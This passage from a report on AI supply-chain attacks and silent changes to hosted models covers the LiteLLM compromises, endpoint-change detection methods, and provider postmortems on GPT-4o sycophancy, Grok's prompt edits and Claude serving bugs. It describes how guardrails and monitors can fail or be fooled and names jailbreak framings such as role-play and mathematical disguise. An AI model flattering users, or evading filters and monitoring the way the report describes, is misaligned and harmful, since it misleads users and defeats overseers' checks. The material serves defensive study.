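The figure of about 2,500 organisations comes from two security firms that reported in August. Help Net Security says that Hudson Rock analysed a 153-gigabyte archive of data stolen in the March attack and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of AWS, Samsung, Cisco and Salesforce. CloudSEK put the number of exposed organisations at close to 2,500. The two figures are close, but they may not be independent if both firms examined the same stolen data. According to Security Arsenal (2026), a third firm, Resecurity, counted credentials exposed across 2,038 code repositories, but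 this can't confirm either estimate because it isn't a count of organisations.

A company's domain can appear in a stolen archive without anyone having broken into that company. A contractor's laptop might have held a login for one of its services, for example. Some of the data may also come from the attack on Trivy, since Snyk found that the malicious Trivy release carried the same credential stealer and sent what it stole to the same infrastructure. The 2,500 is therefore best read as the number of organisations with something exposed in the wider campaign, and the share exposed through LiteLLM's 40 minutes is unknown.

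G DATA's *Supply chain attack on AI infrastructure* (2026) notes that the names of affected companies became known only with CloudSEK's report, five months after the theft. This delay is worrying because a stolen password works until somebody changes it, and a company that did not know it had LiteLLM installed had no reason to change its passwords in March.

### Which defences would have helped

| Defence | March | October |
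|---|---|---|
| Staying pinned to an earlier version | Worked | Worked |
| Using the official Docker image | Worked | Failed for anyone who downloaded 1.107.0 or a general-purpose tag |
| Checking LiteLLM's signature | Not yet available | Failed, because the signature was valid |
| Checking which repository the build came from | No build record to check | Would have exposed the Docker image |
| Comparing the package with the public source | Would have exposed it | Would have exposed it |
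| Waiting a few days before updating | Would have worked | Would have worked |

Cesarano and Monperrus's example of a malicious file with a valid signature from the build system closely matches the October compromise, but not the March one. According to LiteLLM's own report, the March attackers bypassed the pipeline. LiteLLM began signing its Docker images only afterwards, with version 1.83.0-nightly. The March packages came from the project's real PyPI account, which is enough for an installer to accept them but is not a signature.

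Signing might well have helped in March. Dholakia and Jaff adopted it to protect users against uploads made with stolen registry credentials. But it would have worked only if users had checked for a signature and LiteLLM had kept the signing key out of the environment that the scanner could read. In October, verifying the Docker image would only have confirmed, correctly, that LiteLLM's pipeline had produced it.

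LiteLLM replaced its signing key two days after the October attack. In November it switched to keyless signing, in which the pipeline gets a short-lived certificate for each release, so there is no permanent key to steal. An attacker who controls the pipeline could presumably still get a certificate.

A provenance record, which shows the source and process that produced a file, would have been more useful. The build records for the October Docker image listed Berri-AI/litellm as its source. A program that compared this with the expected name would have rejected the image, although a person could easily have missed the hyphen. The check works only if users decide beforehand which repository they will accept. A user who checked only that the record was authentic would have accepted the lookalike.

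Both attacks left the official source code clean, so comparing it with the published package would have exposed either one. LiteLLM made this comparison after March for releases going back to 1.78.0. Few users could do this for every package they install, but a registry or security firm could do it for them.

Waiting is much easier. A team that waits a few days before installing any new version would have avoided both attacks, since the bad versions were gone within hours. Dholakia and Jaff planned such a waiting period for the packages in LiteLLM's own pipeline. But if everyone had waited in March, the user who found the malware because his machine crashed would have found nothing. In October, several security firms spotted the attack within six minutes of publication, according to TecnoAndroid's *LiteLLM compromesso* (2026), so early detection no longer seems to depend on users installing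 the malware first. Both payloads were conspicuous, though, and malware that stayed quiet for a month would outlast most waiting periods. Waiting also does little against a moved tag like those in the Trivy attack, because the version a project requests may be months old even though the code behind it is new.

### Pinning against patching

The retailer's lockfile would have kept out both malicious releases, but also all of the many fixes that LiteLLM published between them.

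In March, LiteLLM told users to pin a known safe version such as 1.82.6. In April, it disclosed a flaw in the code the proxy uses to check API keys. The flaw allowed SQL injection, in which an attacker hides database commands in an ordinary request. It affected versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6, including 1.83.0, the first clean release after the attack. A team that had followed the March advice and stayed on 1.82.6 was safe from the malware, but the database where its proxy stored provider keys was exposed to SQL injection.

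Version 1.84.0 later fixed another flaw, a login bypass that worked in certain configurations. In September, Shriki reported that an attacker could open a session on some gateways with any token, and confirmed this on hundreds of them. On 23 November, LiteLLM announced that the security firm Trail of Bits had helped harden the software and that more fixes were coming.

Jensen and Wang's analysis attributed the October attack to the unrevoked key, a problem that neither pinning nor patching would have helped LiteLLM with. For two days before that, the attack had seemed to support prompt updating, because LiteLLM's first account said that the attacker had probably entered an internal deployment through a recently patched vulnerability. Help Net Security and IT-Administrator both reported this suspicion. The case for prompt updating therefore has to rest on the flaws that users did face.

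LiteLLM went from version 1.82 to 1.107 in seven months, and in June it narrowed its support to the four most recent stable lines. At that pace, a pinned version loses support in about five weeks. Delaying upgrades may also be getting more dangerous. In October 2026 LiteLLM argued that a public patch can give attackers with AI agents an immediate "blueprint" for exploiting the flaw before users have upgraded. This is plausible, given that Shriki's team used an AI coding agent to search LiteLLM's code and found several flaws. In response, LiteLLM opened a private registry on 12 November, through which it distributes fixes for the most severe flaws before publishing them. Users outside the registry could be attacked if someone works out the flaw from the private version before the fix is public.

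A team can combine the two policies by pinning everything, letting ordinary releases age for a few days, and making an exception for security fixes. An attacker could present a malicious release as an urgent fix, so it helps to confirm the fix through an advisory or a security firm that does not depend on the project's own release accounts. Someone also has to read the advisories, and teams that pin a package and forget about it have usually not assigned anyone to do so.

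Smaller updates would also make the decision easier. In November LiteLLM began piloting long-term support versions, which receive fixes without the steady flow of new features. According to Releasebot's *liteLLM Release Notes*, the Docker tag "lts" always points to the newest of these versions. Operators who follow the tag will get fixes without having to choose each one, but they could get malware the same way if an attacker takes over the pipeline again.

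## How often hosted models change behind a fixed name

Users who pinned LiteLLM to an old version could keep the file, but customers of a hosted model have only a name and rely on the provider to keep the same model behind it. Providers publish rules about this, and researchers have recently found cheap ways to check from outside whether an endpoint's behavior has changed.

### What can change

A provider can change a hosted model by training it further, storing its weights with less numerical precision to make each answer cheaper, or editing its system prompt. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) lists three incidents in 2025 in which the chatbot Grok ran on the social network X with a modified system prompt. xAI, which develops Grok, blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

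Serving software and hardware also affect a model's answers. Different graphics processors, or different programs for running the model, can round intermediate results differently, and a tiny difference can change which word the model picks when two are almost equally likely. The provider also decides which machine receives each request. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that made Claude's responses worse. The bugs went unnoticed for weeks and, at their peak, affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

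### Names that move and names that stay

Providers have traditionally offered both dated names, such as claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929, which refer to one snapshot of a model, and aliases, such as claude-sonnet-4-5, which refer to the newest snapshot. In October 2025 Anthropic said that it typically moved its aliases to a new snapshot within a week of its release, and advised customers to use dated names in production.

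Anthropic dropped the dates from its model names starting with the Claude 4.6 generation, and a name such as claude-sonnet-4-6 now refers to a single fixed snapshot, according to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*. The name claude-sonnet-4-5 has the same form, but Anthropic can point it to a different snapshot.

Anthropic promises not to update the weights or configuration behind an existing model name. The promise doesn't cover the request router, the safety classifiers or the sampling logic, which picks each word from the model's probabilities. Anthropic says an update to this infrastructure is the most likely cause if customers notice different behaviour under an unchanged name. A penetration test of an assistant examines the model and the provider's classifiers together, so even this fairly strong promise covers only part of the tested system.

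Google promises less. In July 2026 it told developers that stable models "usually don't change" and recommended them for most production apps, giving gemini-3.5-flash as an example. According to its change log, Google deprecated gemini-3.5-flash on 8 October and began routing requests for it to gemini-3.6-flash. It did the same with gemini-3.7-flash, released only eight weeks earlier, whose requests now go to gemini-3.8-flash. The log has no earlier warning for either model, though Google may have warned customers by email. Applications that used either name kept working but received answers from a different model.

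The three largest providers also eventually retire their fixed names. The table gives their published policies as of autumn 2026, except for Google's notice period, which comes from its July page.

| Provider | Minimum notice | Requests after retirement |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 60 days | Fail |
| OpenAI | Six months for generally available models, three for specialised variants, as little as two weeks for previews; less if safety or compliance requires it | Fail |
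| Google | Two weeks for previews | Sometimes go to a successor |

According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for the Claude models they host, so a model's retirement date can differ by platform.

Providers don't always give the notice they advertise. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 in three months. Both appear to be generally available models, which are due longer notice, and OpenAI gave no reason for the shorter period. Google listed the shutdown of gemini-3-pro-preview eleven days ahead, then redirected the old name to version 3.1.

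A failed request is a nuisance, but the developer learns from it that the model they reviewed is gone. Redirecting the request to another model avoids an outage, but the developer may never learn that their review is out of date.

### GPT-4 and prime numbers

*How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), the best-known early study of changing models, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. In one test, each version had to label 500 numbers as prime or not prime. The March version labelled 97.6% of them correctly and the June version 2.4%, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

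All 500 numbers in the test were prime, and Narayanan and Kapoor objected in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that this made a change in GPT-4's usual guess look like a loss of ability. They found that the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". GPT-3.5 switched in the opposite direction.

On a test made up only of primes, a model that calls every number prime scores 100% and one that calls every number composite scores zero, though neither can tell primes from composites. If half the numbers were composite, both would score 50%, so the test would show no change if a model switched from one behavior to the other, even though every answer would be different.

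The current version of the study includes composite numbers. Chen, Zaharia and Zou also read eight randomly chosen worked answers from the March model and found the reasoning mostly sound and seven of the conclusions correct. This suggests that the March model was not only guessing, but eight answers are too few to be sure.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) found no evidence that the model had lost capability, but concluded that its behaviour had changed for certain prompts. The distinction matters less to a developer whose software acts on the model's answers, because either kind of change can break that software.

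The two versions of GPT-4 also had different dates, and OpenAI never claimed that they were the same model. The study therefore shows what can happen to a customer who uses a name that gets pointed to newer versions, but not that models change behind a fixed name.

### Detecting a change from one letter

Chauvin and colleagues looked for changes that providers had not announced. Earlier methods mostly compared the text of many answers, which is too expensive to repeat every hour. One volunteer project ran a set of benchmarks on five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

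Their method, log probability tracking, uses the log probabilities that some providers return alongside the text. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each one it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The log probability is the natural logarithm of that probability, so 0.5 becomes −0.69 and 0.01 becomes −4.61. Providers that offer this data usually return the log probabilities of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens.

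Token probabilities show changes that aren't visible in the model's text. If a token's probability falls from 61% to 50% but it is still the most likely, a model that always picks the most likely token will give the same answer as before.

The numbers also fluctuate when nothing has changed, because a request's result depends slightly on which other requests the machine processes at the same time, and successive requests may go to different machines. A simple check for equality would raise constant false alarms, so Chauvin and colleagues compare averages. They send the letter "x" and request one token of output, *N* times in each of two periods. Let *a*ᵢ be the average log probability of token *i* in the first period, *b*ᵢ its average in the second, and *n* the number of different tokens that appear. The test statistic is the mean absolute difference:

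*S* = (1/*n*) · (|*a*₁ − *b*₁| + |*a*₂ − *b*₂| + … + |*a*ₙ − *b*ₙ|)

A token missing from one response's list gets the lowest log probability on that list, since its true log probability can't be higher.

Here is an invented example with two tokens and four requests in each period.

| Token | Readings in the first period | Average | Readings in the second period | Average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
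| "The" | −0.50, −0.52, −0.48, −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.70, −0.72, −0.68, −0.70 | −0.70 | 0.20 |
| "A" | −1.20, −1.22, −1.18, −1.20 | −1.20 | −0.90, −0.92, −0.88, −0.90 | −0.90 | 0.30 |

*S* is (0.20 + 0.30)/2 = 0.25. To judge whether that is large, the researchers use a permutation test. They pool all the responses, split them at random into two equal groups, calculate *S* again, and repeat this many times. If the model hasn't changed, the original *S* should not stand out from the others. The *p*-value is the share of splits that give an *S* at least as large as the original.

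Eight responses can be split into two groups of four in 70 ways, few enough to try them all. Only the original split and its mirror image reach an *S* of 0.25, since swapping a single response between the periods roughly halves *S*. The *p*-value is therefore 2/70, or about 0.03, below the usual threshold of 0.05. "The" is the most likely token in both periods, so a developer who read only the model's top choice would not have noticed the change.

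### Comparison with two other methods

To test the method on known changes, Chauvin and colleagues took five open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and made 58 altered copies of each. The models had 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers trained some copies further on up to 512 conversations, deleted a share of the weights in others, and added random noise to the remaining copies.

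They compared log probability tracking with two methods that use only the model's text output. One gives the model 100 multiple-choice algebra questions from a standard benchmark and compares its accuracy on each. The other, Model Equality Testing, compares the distributions of 50-token answers to 25 prompts. The accuracy score in the table (the "area under the curve") is the chance that a method gives an altered model a higher change score than an unaltered one, so random guessing would score 0.5.

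| Method | Accuracy score (95% interval) | Cost per endpoint per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | $146 |

The intervals for the first two methods overlap substantially, so the overall scores don't establish that log probability tracking is more accurate than the algebra questions. Log probability tracking is better at detecting small changes, though. When the researchers deleted weights, it reliably detected the loss of about one in a thousand, compared with one in sixteen for the algebra questions and half for Model Equality Testing. All the methods had difficulty detecting LoRA fine-tuning, which changes the weights far less than ordinary training does.

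The difference in cost is much clearer. The yearly figures correspond to one request per prompt each hour, so ten readings take ten hours to collect. But even at twenty requests an hour, a monitor would cost only about $3 a year.

### 189 endpoints

Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 commercial endpoints from 10 providers, sending the letter "x" every hour for more than four months. They collected over 1.7 million responses. Many endpoints entered the study late or left it early, so the total monitoring time was 42.8 endpoint-years, an average of about twelve weeks per endpoint.

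At this scale, a 5% threshold would have produced tens of thousands of false alarms, so the researchers used a much stricter rule. Each hour they compared the latest 24 responses with the 24 before them, and they recorded a change only if *S* was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. An *S* of 1.0 means the typical token's probability has risen or fallen by a factor of about 2.7. The invented change above, with an *S* of 0.25, would not have counted.

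They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint-year. Rates varied widely between providers:

- Fireworks had 9 changes in 4.1 endpoint-years, the highest rate at 2.2 a year.
- Chutes had the most changes, 11, but over 13 endpoint-years.
- xAI had one change in 2.8 endpoint-years.
- OpenAI had none in 6.9 endpoint-years, which is good evidence that its models changed less often than average, though it would still be consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.4 a year.

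Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, partly because most of the endpoints served such models. But open-weight models also seem to have changed more often. If everything from OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft's Azure counts as closed and everything else as open, the closed models changed about 0.27 times a year and the open ones about 1.1 times. The published totals fit this division, but the closed figure is based on only three changes.

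A hosted open-weight model can change behind a fixed name even if its developers have changed nothing. Anyone can pin the public model file by its hash, but a customer who rents the model from a hosting company doesn't control which file the company loads or how it runs the model.

The researchers wrote to some of the providers in June and July 2025 about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it made changes regularly.

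### What the count leaves out

Nobody outside the providers knows how many changes occurred. Some of the 37 may be false alarms, and two appeared on both the free and paid endpoints for the same model, so each was probably counted twice. The strict rule must also have missed many smaller changes.

The method detects a difference but does not identify its cause or show that it did harm. In one case on Chutes, the tokens changed but their probabilities stayed the same, which Chauvin and colleagues attribute to a superficial change in the tokenizer. Other differences could have come from new hardware, a new system prompt or a different model.

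A change can also leave the first token after "x" the same. The researchers mention a provider that shortens its answers at busy times. A provider could also loosen or remove a separate safety classifier that acts only on suspicious messages. This would be more worrying for security, and it would not change the response to "x".

Most endpoints don't return the log probabilities that this monitoring needs. On OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from more than 60 providers, 164 of the 710 endpoints that responded to the researchers (23%) returned them. The sample is therefore weak evidence about providers that withhold them, and a provider can stop returning them at any time. In September 2025, OpenAI began rejecting requests made through OpenRouter for fewer than 16 tokens from its GPT-4.1 models, which made the monitoring more expensive. A provider that wanted to hide a change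 could also recognise the monitoring requests and answer them with the old model, though Chauvin and colleagues think its reputation would suffer more if anyone found out.

### Monitoring from the text alone

Two methods from 2026 need only the text of the answers, so they work on many more endpoints. One is Stability Monitor, which Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) describe in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*. It sends a fixed set of prompts many times each, 800 requests in all, and turns every answer into a vector with an embedding model. Together these vectors form a fingerprint of the endpoint, and the system takes a new fingerprint every few hours and compares it with the first.

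For each prompt, it calculates the energy distance between the two sets of answers. If *X* and *X*′ are random answers from the first fingerprint and *Y* and *Y*′ are random answers from the second, this is

2·E‖*X* − *Y*‖ − E‖*X* − *X*′‖ − E‖*Y* − *Y*′‖,

where E‖·‖ means the average distance between two vectors. The distance is zero if the two sets come from the same distribution, and it grows as answers from different times become less alike than answers from the same time. The system adds up the distances for all the prompts and runs a permutation test on the total.

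Frequent testing also causes false alarms. With a test every six hours and a 5% threshold, an unchanged endpoint would trigger an alarm about every five days. Stability Monitor instead accumulates evidence over successive fingerprints and reports a change only when the total passes a set level. It then uses the newest fingerprint as its baseline.

Leshin and colleagues tried this on a model they hosted themselves. When they changed the model family, upgraded the version, switched the serving software or reduced the numerical precision, the next fingerprint revealed the change. They needed 18 fingerprints to detect a small change in temperature, the setting that controls how varied the answers are.

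They also monitored several companies that hosted the same open-weight model, Kimi K2. In November 2025, the endpoint run by its developer, Moonshot, was completely stable, while nearly every fingerprint of DeepInfra's endpoint triggered a change event. A provider that spreads requests over different machines can give constantly varying answers, so the system presumably wasn't detecting a new model every few hours. Leshin and colleagues acknowledge that this variation makes it hard to tell a change from constant instability. Counting changes per year makes little sense for such an endpoint. In Ristea and Mavroudis's terms, its name may be unstable even on a single day.

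In December the system flagged a change at another host, Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware providers after a machine failed. This is evidence that the alarms can reflect real changes, including ones that nobody intended as updates to the model.

Stability Monitor examines answers to many prompts and doesn't need log probabilities. However, it needs 800 requests for each fingerprint, while log probability tracking sends one request an hour. The published tests don't show which method is more accurate, because Leshin and colleagues didn't report an error rate on a set of graded changes like the 290 altered models.

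The other text-only method, from the 2026 paper by Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, needs far fewer requests. At temperature zero, a model should always pick its most likely token, so most prompts get the same first token every time. For a few prompts, two tokens are almost exactly tied, and tiny fluctuations determine which one the model returns. The researchers find these prompts by sending many short inputs three times each and keeping those that get different answers. Even a slight change to the model tends to break the tie, after which the model returns the same token every time. The researchers prove that as the temperature approaches zero, a small change becomes almost impossible to detect on an ordinary prompt but, in nearly all cases, increasingly easy to detect on a tied one.

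In tests on altered models, this method reached an accuracy score of 0.9 at a cost of $2.20 a year. It then detected 8 lasting changes across 53 endpoints monitored for 23 days. One matched an entry in the public change log of the hosting company Together AI, which had redirected a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different one with 14 billion on 29 January.

Eight changes in that time is about 2.4 per endpoint-year, nearly three times the earlier rate. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the second study was short, was weighted toward cheap endpoints and used a different counting rule. But they suggest that one change a year is a reasonable, perhaps low, guess for hosted open-weight models.

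### How long a review stays valid

Suppose changes to an endpoint arrive independently and at a constant rate of λ a year. The probability of no change in *t* years is e^(−λ*t*). At one change a year, an endpoint stays the same for six months with probability e^(−0.5), or 61%. Five such endpoints together change five times as often, so the probability that a system relying on all five sees no change in six months is e^(−2.5), or 8%.

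The results depend heavily on the rate:

| Changes per endpoint per year | One endpoint unchanged for six months | Five endpoints all unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.27 (closed models, roughly) | 87% | 51% |
| 0.86 (all 189 endpoints) | 65% | 12% |
| 1 | 61% | 8% |
| 2.2 (Fireworks) | 33% | 0.4% |

The weakest assumption is that endpoints change independently. A provider that upgrades its serving software may change all its endpoints on the same day. If five endpoints always changed together, the chance that all of them would go six months without changing would be 61%, the same as for one. For five endpoints at one provider, the chance is probably between 8% and 61%. The rate of change isn't constant either, since providers change models more often around new releases and retirements.

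After a change, the team can no longer assume that its review applies, though the system may still be safe. At one change a year, a team would have to repeat its review every 38 days to be 90% sure that a single endpoint was still the one it had reviewed. With five independent endpoints, it would have to do so about every eight days, which is too often to be practical for a penetration test.

Monitoring lets the team run tests when something has changed rather than on a fixed schedule. If the retailer's provider returns log probabilities, the team could monitor its chat model for a few cents a year and would probably detect a substantial change within a day or so. For the embedding model, it could send the same sentence every day and compare the vectors. An alarm would not show what had changed, so the team would still need a short set of its own tests, including one that checks whether the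 filter recognises a refusal.

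## When a provider's update changes a model already in use

Monitoring can show that a hosted model has changed, but usually only the provider can say what changed and why. OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic have each published an explanation after a change went wrong. Outsiders can check only parts of these explanations.

### GPT-4o and flattery

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI had already made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in under a year, all under the name GPT-4o.

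OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which reward signals score the model's responses and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them separately. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, and users sometimes reward agreement. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

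The update did well on OpenAI's prepared test questions, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could have confirmed their impression, so it relied on the favorable results. The model was doing harm by agreeing with ordinary users, while the safety evaluations that could block a launch mostly concerned harm by malicious users.

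OpenAI watched usage and user feedback over the weekend and decided by Sunday that the update had failed. It edited the system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours. Someone who used ChatGPT from Thursday to Tuesday could have used the updated model, then the updated model with a new prompt, then the old model again. OpenAI had not announced the update because it expected the effect to be subtle. In its account, OpenAI mentions no way for users to go back to the earlier version themselves.

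### Grok's instructions

The instructions that xAI's software sent to the model caused the Grok incidents of 2025. In the first, in February, Grok stopped showing results containing claims that Elon Musk and Donald Trump spread misinformation. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reports that xAI's co-founder Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee who had changed the prompt without approval.

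At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, somebody edited the prompt of the Grok bot that replies to posts on X. The bot began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, and users shared screenshots. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* quotes xAI's admission that the editor had bypassed its review process, so no test could catch the change. xAI promised stricter checks and a 24-hour monitoring team, and began publishing Grok's prompts. xAI did not say who had made the edit or exactly what it contained.

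The worst incident began at about 11 p.m. on 7 July, when xAI updated code that runs before a post reaches the model. According to xAI's statement in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the update accidentally added old instructions, including instructions not to fear offending "people who are politically correct" and to reflect the tone of the post Grok was answering. Grok produced antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler, sometimes unprompted. xAI's staff noticed the next morning, and the update was live for 16 hours before the company switched the bot off. Staff then tested the instructions piece by piece to find the lines responsible.

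An anonymous repost, *Groks instructies*, reproduces a longer version of the statement. In it, xAI says it tests every new model first alone and then in the bot, with the system prompt and tools. xAI does not say whether it ran those tests on the code update of 7 July. If it ran them only for new models, they could not have caught this fault. Publishing the prompt would not necessarily have helped either, since other code can add lines to it later.

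In the *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), from Senator Hickenlooper's office, US lawmakers asked xAI whether evaluations before the updates of 14 May and 4 July had given any warning. The 4 July update was a release Musk had advertised, but xAI blamed the antisemitism on a code update made three days later. Outsiders could not test either explanation.

Users of the bot could only ignore it. According to the reposted statement, no other service using a Grok model was affected, so a business that rented the model directly would presumably have seen no difference.

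### Three faults in serving Claude

In August 2025, infrastructure bugs affected businesses using Claude through Anthropic's programming interface (API), as well as users of Anthropic's own apps. At their worst, the bugs affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping bugs, none of which involved new model weights.

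The first began on 5 August, when a routing error sent about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for a forthcoming version with a much longer context window (the amount of text the model can take in at once). On 29 August, a routine change to traffic balancing increased the number of misrouted requests, and their share peaked at 16% two days later. Routing was also "sticky", so a user who reached a wrong server tended to stay on it. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, had at least one message sent to the wrong servers.

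The second fault, from 25 August, occasionally gave a high probability to words that made no sense in context. An answer to an English question might have Thai characters in the middle, or code might contain an obvious syntax error.

The third came from removing a workaround. In December 2024 Anthropic's engineers had found that the software on one type of chip sometimes dropped the most likely next word from consideration, and they added a workaround. In August they fixed what they took to be the cause and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding a deeper bug in the compiler. With some batch sizes and model configurations, the system again dropped the most likely word, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. The engineers had unknowingly relied on the workaround to mask the compiler bug, which was a behavioural coupling within their own system.

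Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish these complaints from the usual ones. It opened an investigation late in the month. Its benchmarks, safety evaluations and trial deployments to small groups had missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read.

A customer's own tests might not have caught the problem either. Suppose the retailer had sent 20 questions to Sonnet 4 in mid-August. If each request had an independent 0.8% chance of being misrouted, the chance of at least one being misrouted was 1 − 0.992²⁰, or about 15%, and the answer might still have looked fine. At the worst hour, when 16% of requests were misrouted, that chance was about 97%.

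Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the incident's entry on the company's status page, told customers on 12 September that it had found the causes and saw no ongoing problems, more than five weeks after the first fault appeared. According to the postmortem, the routing fix had reached all of Anthropic's own platform by 16 September and Amazon's by 18 September, so a customer who retested on the 12th may have done so before the fix arrived. No setting let customers avoid the faults, but switching to Amazon's or Google's platform would have helped. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of requests on Amazon's platform and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's, and neither platform had the other two faults.

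### Claude Code in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic published a similar account, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, this time about changes to its products. It says that the API was unaffected.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code to shorten long waits. Although it announced the change in the product and users could reverse it with one command, most kept the new default. Enough of them complained about the results that Anthropic restored the previous default on 7 April.

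On 26 March, Anthropic released a change meant to delete Claude's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after an hour away. A bug made it delete reasoning at every turn from then on, so Claude became forgetful and repeated itself. Human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests and use by Anthropic's own staff had not caught the bug. An unrelated experiment on internal servers and a change to the display made it harder to reproduce. Anthropic fixed it on 10 April.

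The last change added an instruction to the system prompt to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers usually to 100. Weeks of internal testing had shown no decline. After complaints, Anthropic removed the prompt's lines one at a time and ran a wider set of tests. One of these showed a 3% drop for both Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April, four days after releasing it.

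In both of Anthropic's accounts, users' complaints prompted the investigation. A support assistant's customers are less likely to make useful complaints, because they don't know what its answers were like last month. They are even less likely to report that a filter has stopped working, partly because some of them would prefer it off.

### How a change reaches a customer's safeguards

None of these accounts describes a customer's security filter failing because of the update. They document more modest effects on customers' settings.

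Top-p is a setting that restricts the model to its most likely next words, up to a total probability such as 0.99. After the August faults, Anthropic replaced an approximate calculation with an exact one, and said that in rare cases customers might benefit from adjusting their top-p. A fix that restored the model's quality could therefore leave a customer with a setting tuned to the faulty version.

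Anthropic builds its coding tool, Claude Code, on its own models. It says that each model behaves slightly differently and that it adjusts Claude Code to each one before release. It now plans to test every change to Claude Code's system prompt separately on each model. A company that builds on another company's model has to do the same work with less information about the model.

The more serious effects are inferences, though the mechanisms are simple. A rule that looks for an apology stops firing when refusals no longer contain one, as in the retailer's case. A numerical threshold can fail more gradually. Suppose the retailer's classifier scores each answer from 0 to 1 and blocks anything above 0.8. With the old model, the scores of harmless answers follow a bell curve with an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, so the classifier wrongly blocks about 14 in 10,000. The new model's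 slightly different style raises the average to 0.6. The classifier now blocks about 230 in 10,000, although neither it nor the threshold has changed. The team might respond to complaints by raising the threshold, which would let some harmful answers through.

An update can also change how a model interprets the same instructions. The retailer's system prompt might tell the assistant to be accommodating but to refuse refunds without an order number. A model trained to be more agreeable may give more weight to being accommodating. The GPT-4o update makes this plausible, but OpenAI did not report any such case.

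The missing-word bug could have done more direct damage. Many companies use a small, cheap model as a filter and have it answer with a single word, such as "safe" or "unsafe". If the serving software drops the most likely word, the filter outputs the second most likely, which is the opposite verdict. Anthropic confirmed that the bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5, a small model that would suit this job. It is unknown whether any filter's verdicts were reversed.

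### A guardrail revised six times

Safeguards change too, often because their makers are trying to keep up with attackers. Sangfor, a security company in Shenzhen, sells a guardrail model that screens the input and output of a customer's language model. The company deployed a 1.7-billion-parameter version on 30 March 2026 and had revised it six times by June. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), some of whom work for Sangfor, describe the process and its results in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*.

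Each revision starts when the guardrail misses a threat. Sangfor's staff confirm the problem and collect at least 30 examples. Other language models use these to generate about 4,000 harmful and harmless training samples, and software discards many that the current guardrail already handles well. Sangfor then trains a fresh model on the selected samples from this and every earlier round, so that the new version still detects old threats. The process takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work.

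The results use the F1 score. If TP is the number of harmful items the guardrail catches, FN the number it misses, and FP the number of harmless items it wrongly blocks, then

F1 = 100 · 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

The table gives guardrail scores on test sets drawn mostly from real customer traffic. A perfect guardrail scores 100. The original version is v0, and the last revision is v6.

| Threat | v0 | First version trained on it | v6 |
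|---|---|---|---|
| Requests rewritten in classical Chinese | 72.68 | 96.65 (v1) | 96.24 |
| Misinformation about territorial sovereignty | 21.56 | 98.98 (v2) | 99.12 |
| Misinformation about physical harm | 60.96 | 99.21 (v3) | 99.22 |
| Help with gambling | 52.42 | 98.61 (v4) | 98.20 |
| Role-play framing | 84.13 | 98.44 (v5) | 97.87 |
| Requests disguised in mathematical notation | 57.95 | 97.00 (v6) | 97.00 |

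Later versions kept nearly all the protection earlier ones had gained. The largest decline was on classical Chinese, where the score fell from 96.65 to 95.23 by the fourth revision and then mostly recovered. On six general safety benchmarks, the final version scored higher than the original on five and 0.24 points lower on the sixth.

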